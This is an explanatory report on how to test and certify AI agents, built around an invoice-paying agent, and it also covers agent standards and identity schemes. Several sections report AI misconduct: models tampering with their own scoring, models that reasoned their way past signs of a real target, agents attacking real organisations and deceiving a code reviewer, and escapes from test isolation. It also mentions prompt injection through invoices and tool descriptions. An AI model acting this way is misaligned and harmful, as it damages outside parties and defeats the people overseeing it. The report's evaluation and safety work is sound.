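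Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose both get 95% of invoices right across 100 kinds of invoice. One always fails on the same five kinds, so the customer can send those to an employee. The other fails at random, so the customer would have to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score. If *p* is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.81. A task the agent gets right half the time should score 0, but with only five runs, as in the researchers' experiment, it would score 0.2 on average by chance, so the measure slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents.

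Rabanser and colleagues applied this score and eleven other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose markedly over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the more open-ended assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways of reaching a solution. A vendor that replaces the model in its purchasing agent with a more accurate one can't assume that the agent will also become more consistent.

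Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in customer service for every model. This is worrying for purchasing agents, which do similar work, although the newest models broke the rules much less often and severe violations were rare. The study is a limited guide to any particular product because the researchers used one set of surrounding software for each group of tasks, relied on an AI judge to find violations, and did not test attacks. The customer-service sample is also small. Even if an agent succeeded at all 26 tasks, researchers could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 11%, by the rule of three.

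Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. They calculate safety separately, as

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation).

A severity-weighted score can still hide rare but serious failures. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with a severity of 0.25 scores 0.9975, and so does one that breaks a rule in 0.25% of tasks with the maximum severity of 1. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A validator should therefore describe the worst failures individually as well as reporting the failure rate.

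### Faulty tests and cheating

An agent can score poorly because the test is faulty. The customer-service tasks came from the benchmark τ-bench, which originally had 50 airline tasks. In 2025, other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Agents were much more accurate on the 26 than on the original 50. Their confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. But their consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad tasks probably did not cause those problems.

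Faults in a benchmark can also inflate an agent's score. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. They estimated that such faults can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. They propose a checklist for benchmark designers, and applying it to one set of security tasks reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

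Widely used benchmarks can be flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's tasks had also appeared in models' training data, which can make models look more capable than they are. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The same year, OpenAI also found defects in SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks.

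The purchasing agent's test could have the same weakness if the answer key is just what the finance department paid last year. Suppose staff made 2 wrong payments in every 1,000 and nobody noticed. A perfect agent would appear to get 2 invoices in 1,000 wrong and would fail, while an agent that copied the staff's mistakes would appear perfect. Two people should re-examine every case in which the agent's answer differs from the key, plus a random sample of those in which it matches. The validator should also check that an agent that does nothing fails the test.

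Agents can also pass a sound test by cheating. A purchasing agent might find the file with the correct answers, or edit the test ledger to show a payment that never happened. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Because this choice can change the result about 24-fold, a validator should publish both figures.

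Hsu and colleagues recommend protecting the answers, checking whether anyone can manipulate the scoring, changing the scenarios regularly and investigating unusual successes. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit criteria protected against gaming. For the purchasing agent, the simplest safeguard is to score each run from the balance of a test bank account that the agent cannot edit. Reading the full record of a run also helps, because it can show that the agent searched for the answer key before making a correct payment.

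The most direct evidence that loopholes matter comes from training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model interfered with its own scoring and was willing to attack simulated outside companies to complete a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence for removing loopholes from training, but only indirect evidence that a validator's checks will catch cheating in a test. Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

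### When the model recognises a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test because its model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. For example, if every test invoice comes from "Example Supplier Ltd" and asks for payment to account 00000000, a low error rate may not carry over to live invoices. A model will look safer than it is if it is more careful when it detects a test, and more dangerous if it is more reckless because nothing seems real.

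Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In one of the security tests described below, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached the real internet. It first wrote in its reasoning that the step it was considering would be a real attack if the internet were real, and was "NOT okay". It then concluded on weak grounds that everything was simulated, and went ahead. Anthropic has named motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task as the two probable failures in the models' behaviour.

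To learn how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, Anthropic is re-running its models with targeted changes to their surroundings and examining their internal states. A validator without access to the model's internals can still change the surroundings. It could give the purchasing agent two versions of the same invoices, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compare the error rates. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% with reasonable reliability would take about 1,100 invoices in each version.

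This experiment measures the problem but does not remove it. If the rates are the same, the model may have ignored the signs, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing test results with live payments gives further evidence, because the customer cares about live work. If the agent makes no wrong payments in 3,000 test invoices but 15 in the first 3,000 live ones, the test was unrealistic in some way, whether or not the model recognised it as a test.

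### Tests that reached real systems

A more realistic test can also bring the agent closer to real people and organisations. In the summer of 2026, developers and testers disclosed several cases in which agents went beyond a cybersecurity test and acted against outsiders.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who reviewed it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

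AISI was responsible for the set-up. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff contained it within about an hour of detection.

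Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did nothing similar in 44 runs between them, which is only enough to suggest a rate below about 7%. The results are also hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent, as one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

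Anthropic's case was different because the internet access was a mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that METR later investigated, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, beginning in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside security-testing firm that owned the environment, had left it connected.

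Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a validator who ran the test a few hundred times would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. A developer that tests on this scale will eventually encounter very rare behaviour and needs safeguards that don't depend on having seen it before.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but did not stop. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, as described above. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. This may mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

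Anthropic has since counted a fourth incident, also in a test built by the same partner. In a wider search, it scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this flagged. It found no other case as serious. As discussed earlier, Claude may share blind spots with the Claude model it is checking, although the first scan relied on simple signs such as web addresses.

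Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases and led some models to take real-world offensive action. The Record noted that the firm did not give the total number of incidents.

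Google later confirmed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity skills (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but this does not establish that Irregular set up that test.

Irregular and Anthropic share responsibility in the Irregular cases. Irregular provided the environment, while Anthropic wrote false instructions and did not check the connection. Anthropic says that either company could have prevented the incidents by testing the isolation beforehand or monitoring the runs, and that it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. The cases also show a risk of having so few validators. When several developers rely on one firm, a single mistake in its set-up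 can affect them all.

### What stopped, and what resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Internal tests resumed after a short break. Outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold longer but had resumed by 31 August under new conditions. AISI stopped all evaluations related to its incident and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Both organisations said they intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

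AISI then faced a separate obstacle when the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The administration reversed this policy in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister responsible for AI, was confident that testing would go ahead but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. A public validator can therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work or the developer's willingness to cooperate.

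Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. They are for a much more dangerous kind of test than one with invoices, but most of them suit the purchasing agent too:

| Anthropic's practice | A version for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Allow no outside connection except to the model itself | Replace the email service and the bank with isolated copies |
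| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | Try to send an outside email and a one-cent payment, and confirm that both fail |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Have a person complete the job by permitted means first |
| State limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment | Write "do not contact suppliers", not "you cannot contact suppliers" |
| Monitor each run and stop it if the agent goes beyond its scope | End the run if the agent tries to reach any address outside the test |

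The difference in wording in the fourth row addresses what went wrong at Irregular. Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access gives it a reason to treat everything it meets as part of the exercise, whereas an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has misconfigured the connection.

Testers also need to check the names they invent. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. A tester who invents a supplier for the purchasing agent could make the same mistake, and if the isolation also failed, the agent might email or pay a real business.

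There is some evidence that isolation works when it is set up properly. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own isolation software. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though without compromising anything beyond the test. This is first-party evidence, and it suggests that testers should worry at least as much about their own mistakes as about a model's ability to escape.

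Anthropic's conditions also give the company some influence over how outsiders test its models. An evaluator who thinks a realistic test needs internet access has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. This is reasonable after the events of the summer, but it is another reason to want common rules that no single developer writes.

### The scientists' letter

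On 13 October 2026, several hundred scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about these failures (around 400 scientists according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, and 463 according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*). The signatories ask organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately, starting by disconnecting those models from outside networks. They also want an international body to standardise safer ways of allowing access and to track containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

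Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The Irregular cases largely support him on engineering failure, because the main cause was an open connection that ordinary checks could have caught. The Hugging Face case supports him less clearly. The Record distinguishes it from the others as a genuine escape from an isolated environment, and Anthropic reports that the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The letter's first request doesn't depend on who is right about existential risk, because better containment would help whether a failure starts with a tester's mistake or a model's attempt to get out.

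Cutting every connection would stop an agent like the purchasing agent from working, because its model usually runs on the developer's servers. The developer could host the whole test inside its own isolated network, but it would then control a test of its own model. Anthropic's rule of allowing a connection only to the model is probably the closest most validators can get to complete disconnection.

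## Standards that already apply to agents

The practices that Anthropic gives to outside testers are one company's rules, but a buyer comparing agents from several vendors needs rules that apply to all of them. Many AI standards, frameworks and certificates exist. They differ in what they cover and in whether they require an outsider to test how the agent behaves.

### How a company manages AI

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. It chooses controls from a list in the standard or justifies leaving them out, then audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An auditor from a certification body reads the documents, interviews staff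 and samples records to check whether people follow the routines.

One of the listed controls covers testing, but the organisation designs the tests and sets the passing score. An auditor could confirm that the purchasing agent's vendor tests every release on 200 invoices and that a manager signs the results, without judging whether 200 is enough. By the rule of three, 200 invoices processed without error support only a claim that the error rate is below 1.5%, which is 15 times the 0.1% the vendor claims.

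The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A vendor could hold a valid certificate that covers its consulting arm but not the team that builds the agent. The certificate states its scope, so a buyer can check this quickly.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent, which makes the certificate more reliable but doesn't extend what it covers.

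### European standards and BSI's new schemes

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools. These standards concern products more directly, covering subjects including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, but the full set is late and unfinished. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, though its vendor could still borrow from the standards on accuracy or record-keeping.

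BSI launched three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One covers high-risk biometric systems and follows the AI Act's procedure. It is a pilot that helps companies prepare, because BSI does not yet have the designation it needs to issue the formal certificate.

BSI's performance assessment for applications built on large language models (LLMs) is closer to what a purchasing agent needs. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's data, instructions and filters. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language, and how good summaries are. These measures suit a chatbot, but a purchasing agent could do well on all of them and still pay a forged invoice.

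The remaining scheme assesses how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product. It draws on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. A successful company gets a certificate, BSI's Mark of Trust and a technical report, which should be more informative than the mark. Buyers could easily mistake the mark for a promise about how the product behaves, though BSI has assessed the developer's risk management.

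Biometric Update suggests asking what a certificate will be recognised for. For example, the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, one of BSI's competitors, in March 2026 to assess the same kinds of biometric system as BSI, but DEKRA has not announced a designation under the AI Act either. Accreditation is good evidence of competence, but it does not by itself give DEKRA's assessments legal effect under the Act.

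### AIUC-1, a certificate for individual agents

AIUC-1 was written for agents from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society (which covers misuse such as cyberattacks). Much of the public description comes from firms that sell the audits. Schellman, one of these firms, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the certificate applies to a specific deployment of an agent and that the process usually takes four to eight weeks.

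The customer chooses which agents to submit, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC collects policies, technical documents and existing test procedures, looks for gaps, and helps the customer close them. It then tests the agent for false statements, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. An independent auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, which sells these audits, says the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. BSI sells an audit of operational controls for the same scheme.

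AIUC's technical tests come much closer to validating an agent than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC repeats them every quarter between annual audits, which partly solves the problem of outdated certificates. But a vendor that changes its model every two months releases six versions a year, and four rounds of testing can cover at most four of them.

The scheme's weak point is independence. AIUC writes the standard, advises the customer on how to meet it and runs the technical tests before the auditor makes a decision. Schellman emphasises that it only assesses and never advises, so that its findings are objective, but the auditor is still judging test results that it did not produce. AIUC, rather than a public authority, also seems to accredit the auditors.

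arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality site, cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of one small company. Sensiba's account is more favourable. It points out that AIUC developed the standard with MITRE (a US non-profit research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and that more than 250 security leaders support it. Outside advice of this kind can improve the controls, but it does not make the testing independent.

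AIUC's link to insurance could make its certification more or less reliable. Drata, which sells compliance software, notes in its announcement *New Framework Support* (2026) that customers can pair AIUC-1 with AI insurance as part of AIUC's business model. If AIUC bears some of the losses when a certified agent fails, it has a strong reason to test rigorously. If it earns fees while another insurer bears the losses, its incentives look more like those of the auditors in Gujarat.

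### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

In February 2026, NIST started a programme specifically for agents, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which has three strands. First, NIST supports industry-led standards and represents US interests in international standards bodies. Second, it works with developers to remove obstacles to open protocols for agents, while the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software. Third, NIST researches agent security and how agents prove their identity.

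So far this work has produced guidance and plans but no certificate. A presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", so "SI agents" in NIST's recent documents means AI agents.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most developed guidance so far on agents that exceed their instructions. Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, so they apply to validators as well as developers. They include giving agents only the access they need, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and preparing ways to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, which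 is sensible after the summer's incidents.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices also define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that compromise the operator's rules or controls. But an action that results from a prompt injection counts as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker.

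This creates an odd distinction for the purchasing agent. If it splits a large invoice into smaller payments to get around its limit, without being told to, that could be a control incident. If it pays a fraudster because of a hidden instruction in an invoice, that would normally not be one, even though the customer loses money either way. A validator should report both kinds of failure, but separately, because a better email filter might prevent the fraudulent payment but would not stop the agent from splitting invoices.

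NIST's more detailed security controls for agents are further off. It is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to different kinds of AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume on agents last and gives 2027 as the target for finishing the series. NIST had intended to publish the first drafts by June 2026, but in October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify).

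Other plans could help validators examine logs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will study how monitoring and logging should change for AI, which could lead it to update its guidance on managing logs.

Singapore's government acted earlier. In January 2026 it launched a framework for companies that deploy agents, developed by its Infocomm Media Development Authority, and described it as the first in the world to offer comprehensive guidance of this kind (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

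Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May update to the framework that added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The advice could help a finance department design a better approval step for large payments. But the framework is a best-practice guide, so a vendor's statement that it follows the framework is only a first-party claim.

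### Giving the agent its own identity

Checking whether the purchasing agent's log is complete requires knowing which payments the agent made, which is difficult to establish. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by two NIST specialists, says that people commonly give agents their own login details.

If the finance manager does this, the bank records her name against both the agent's 50,000 payments a year and the 500 she makes herself. If the validator then finds 20 payments with no entry in the agent's log, it can't tell from the bank's records whether she made them by hand or the agent made them without logging them.

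The remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to link them to the person or system that operates it. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents in April 2026 (summarised in Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, the guidance calls for keeping a registry of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent not on it.

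Much of the technology already exists, because companies have long had to identify ordinary software:

| Standard | What it does | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a program a short-lived signed document that proves which program it is | Shows that a payment request came from this agent |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets an account's owner grant limited access through a token, without sharing a password | Lets the agent make payments but not add users to the bank account |
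| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds detailed conditions to an OAuth request | Limits a token to $3,200 for one supplier |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless without the key | Stops a thief who finds the token in a log file |

To make a payment, for example, the agent could present its SPIFFE document to the customer's authorisation server and request permission to pay $3,200 to a named supplier. The server would check the request against the customer's rules and issue a token that expires in five minutes. The bank connection would check the token, confirm that the agent holds the matching key, and make the payment. It would then record the agent's identifier and the department the agent was acting for.

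A validator can try to break this arrangement by presenting the token after six minutes, using it from another computer without the key, or requesting $3,201. All three attempts should fail. The validator could also withdraw the agent's permission during a job and time how long the payments continue. These tests are cheap and have clear results, unlike many tests of the model.

An ordinary API key (a fixed code that gives a program access to a service) is much weaker evidence. Anyone with a copy can use it, and it often stays valid for months, so the bank's log would show which key was used to make a payment but not which program used it.

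In October, NIST followed its August post with ten design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include that an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that the agent should leave a tamper-evident record it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. For the purchasing agent, this means software outside the model should decide whether a payment is allowed.

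NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate working systems in its laboratory and then publish a practice guide with example designs. In November the project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still collecting comments. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre.)

The hardest gap to close is delegation between agents. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second agent to check a supplier, and that agent asks a third to release the payment. The bank may see only the third agent, although the error began with the first. WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that NIST treats such chains as an open question. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the original permission along the chain and help ensure that it narrows at each step. Until a method like this is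 widely used, the validator will have to reconstruct the chain from each agent's log.

A more basic limit is that verifying an agent's identity does not prevent it from being deceived. An agent that accepts a forged invoice will pay the fraudster using valid credentials. The records will show which agent paid and on whose authority, but the validator will still have to find out why the agent paid.

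### Connecting the agent to its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect an agent to tools. A program called an MCP server lists its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and the agent's software sends tool calls to the server in a standard format.

If the purchasing agent reaches its bank and email through MCP, a validator can replace both with isolated copies without rewriting the agent. The validator can also record every call made through MCP, though it would miss anything the agent does by another route.

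But MCP doesn't make a tool safe. The model reads the tool descriptions, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. A server can also change its tools after the test, so the validator should save the complete tool list, including the descriptions, with the results. NIST's specialists are also concerned about elicitation, an MCP feature that allows requests for more information from the user during a task. Someone could misuse it to get a password, and the agent could then act under the user's name. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, and a validator can check whether the agent's software enforces that.

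### How the standards compare

| Standard or scheme | What it covers | Who assesses it | Does meeting it require a behaviour test? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | The auditor need not test; the organisation sets its own tests | In use since 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | An accreditation body | No | Published in 2025 |
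| European standards for the AI Act | High-risk AI systems and how their makers control quality | The maker or an officially designated body | Probably, for subjects such as accuracy | Unfinished |
| NIST's identity principles | An agent's credentials and permissions | Nobody | No | Published; practice guide to follow |
| NIST's control overlay for agents | Security controls around an agent | Nobody yet | Not yet settled | Planned for 2027 |
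| US incident practices | Training and evaluation of agents | Nobody | No | Published, voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | How companies deploy agents | Nobody | No outside test | Updated in May 2026, voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | One agent deployment | AIUC tests; an accredited firm audits | Yes | In use |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished LLM application | BSI | Yes, mainly of the text it produces | Launched in October 2026 |
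| BSI risk management assessment | How a developer controls one product's risks | BSI | Not necessarily | Launched in October 2026 |
| BSI biometric assessment | High-risk biometric systems | BSI | In some cases | Pilot |
| SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP | Identity, access and tool connections | Usually nobody | No | In use; extensions for agents in development |

### Two certificates for the purchasing agent

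If the purchasing agent's vendor had both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate, a buyer would learn a fair amount from them, but less than the buyer might assume from seeing both logos on the vendor's website.

| What the buyer wants to know | From ISO/IEC 42001 | From AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices lead to a wrong payment? | The vendor has a procedure for testing | The agent passed tests for false statements and unsafe tool calls, though not necessarily on invoices like the buyer's |
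| Does the agent stay within its permissions? | The vendor has a procedure for managing risks | Someone tried to make the agent misuse its tools, and an auditor reviewed its configuration |
| Is the record of payments complete? | The vendor has rules about keeping records | An auditor reviewed logs, but may not have compared them with a bank statement |
| Will the next update get the same care? | Fairly good evidence, if the certificate covers the right team | The next quarterly test may catch a problem |

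"Thousands of adversarial prompts" can also include few tests of any particular failure. Suppose AIUC uses 5,000 prompts and divides them equally among the five risks that Schellman lists. Only 1,000 would concern unsafe tool calls, and perhaps 100 of these would involve payments. If the agent resisted all 100, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 3% on similar prompts. The buyer should therefore ask how many tests involved payments, how many the agent failed, and how much money the worst failure would have cost.

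The buyer should also compare its own settings with the test's. An agent that passed with a $500 limit and no access to supplier records poses a different risk from one that can pay $5,000 and edit bank details. For ISO/IEC 42001, the useful documents are the certificate's scope and the list of controls the vendor left out, with the vendor's reasons.

Schellman advises vendors with mature AI governance to start with ISO/IEC 42001, and those with stronger technical safeguards to start with AIUC-1. This is reasonable for the vendor, but the first certificate a buyer sees will tend to cover what the vendor already does well. A buyer worried about wrongful payments will usually learn more from AIUC-1, if it can see the test results. The buyer would still have to run the agent on about 3,000 of its own invoices to support the claimed error rate, because neither certificate provides that rate.

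## What a common standard would contain and who would write it

A buyer could skip its own test of 3,000 invoices if a standard required the vendor to pay for one and publish the result. None of the standards above requires this, but recent proposals for agents overlap considerably. BBB National Programs, a US non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, sent its *Comments in Response to RFI* to NIST in March 2026. It called for controls on tools, thresholds for human involvement, logs, incident plans and rules on what an agent may remember. BBB sells certification and would like to certify agents, so it has an interest in what a standard requires, but NIST's identity principles and the US incident practices address many of the same topics.

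### Seven requirements

| Requirement | For the purchasing agent | How far the proposals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | The agent has its own login, and a named manager answers for it | NIST and the security agencies of five countries want agents to have their own identity |
| Limits of authority | Caps on the total paid per invoice and per day | Widely shared |
| Logging | A tamper-evident entry for every payment, with a statement of what the log leaves out | Widely shared for logs, much less for stating the gaps |
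| Tests with a stated error rate | A rate for wrong payments and one for unpaid invoices | Most want tests, but few give a number |
| Human power to stop the agent | An employee can halt all payments at once | Shared by BBB and the US incident practices, in different forms |
| Re-testing on change | A new model, tool or payment limit triggers a test | Shared in principle, with no agreement on which changes count |
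| Incident reporting | The vendor tells its other customers about a wrong payment that could happen to them | BBB asks for a response plan, and the scientists' letter for reports to an international body |

Agreement is strongest on controls that ordinary software can enforce and weakest on the error rate, which is what a finance department most wants to know. A common standard should include BBB's rules on memory as well as the payment limits, because an agent's memory can retain a false account number.

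### How vague wording lets a poor agent pass

A clause on limits for the purchasing agent might read:

> Software outside the model shall block any payment that would bring the total for one invoice above $5,000, or the total for one day above $200,000, until a named employee approves it. The validator shall try to exceed both limits, including by splitting invoices and by sending emails that claim a manager's authority. The agent fails if any attempt succeeds.

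A clause on errors might read:

> Before release, and after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, a validator shall run the agent on a random sample of the customer's invoices from the past year. The results shall show, with 95% confidence, that the wrong-payment rate is below 0.1%. The agent shall leave no more than 2% of genuine invoices unpaid after three working days. The validator shall report every attempt.

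Standards often use softer language, such as "the provider shall test the agent appropriately and keep errors at an acceptable level". Suppose an agent gets 1 invoice in 100 wrong, or 500 wrong payments a year. Under the soft wording, the vendor could test it on 50 invoices, and it would have a 61% chance of making no mistakes (0.99^50). If it failed, the vendor could test it on 50 more, raising the chance of at least one clean test to 84%. The vendor could then truthfully state that it had tested the agent and found no errors. Under the precise clause, the same agent would make about 30 wrong payments in 3,000 invoices and would have practically no chance of passing.

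The soft version of the other clause, "the provider shall place appropriate limits on the agent's authority", is even easier to meet, because a sentence in the agent's instructions would satisfy it.

European reviewers already look for this kind of weakness. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it uses for standards under the AI Act. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Wording such as "appropriately" and "acceptable" would fail both criteria.

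### Results or processes, general or sectoral, thresholds or disclosure

The clause on errors requires a result. The drafters could instead require a process, such as a documented test before each release. A required result is hard to meet with paperwork alone, and it leaves the vendor free to choose its methods, but it covers only what someone thought to measure in the version tested. A required process is easier to check and gives better evidence of how the vendor will handle the next version, although a vendor can faithfully follow a bad procedure. Kim and colleagues treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary and each as incomplete.

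European law also uses both kinds of requirement. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, while the Commission's checklist recommends requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources. For the purchasing agent, it makes sense to require results for payments and limits, because a validator can count them, and processes for updates and incidents, because those haven't happened yet.

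A general standard suits vendors that sell the same agent to hospitals and retailers. It would also spare the few available validators from learning separate rules for each sector, in a field that Groves and colleagues found fragmented and largely ad hoc in 2025. But what counts as an error differs between an agent that pays invoices and one that schedules operations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for evaluations built for different contexts. BBB would require more documentation and review in areas such as employment, healthcare and finance. The seven requirements could form a common core, with a short annex for each sector that defines the errors and sets the tests. The payments annex, for example, would list paying an invoice twice as an error.

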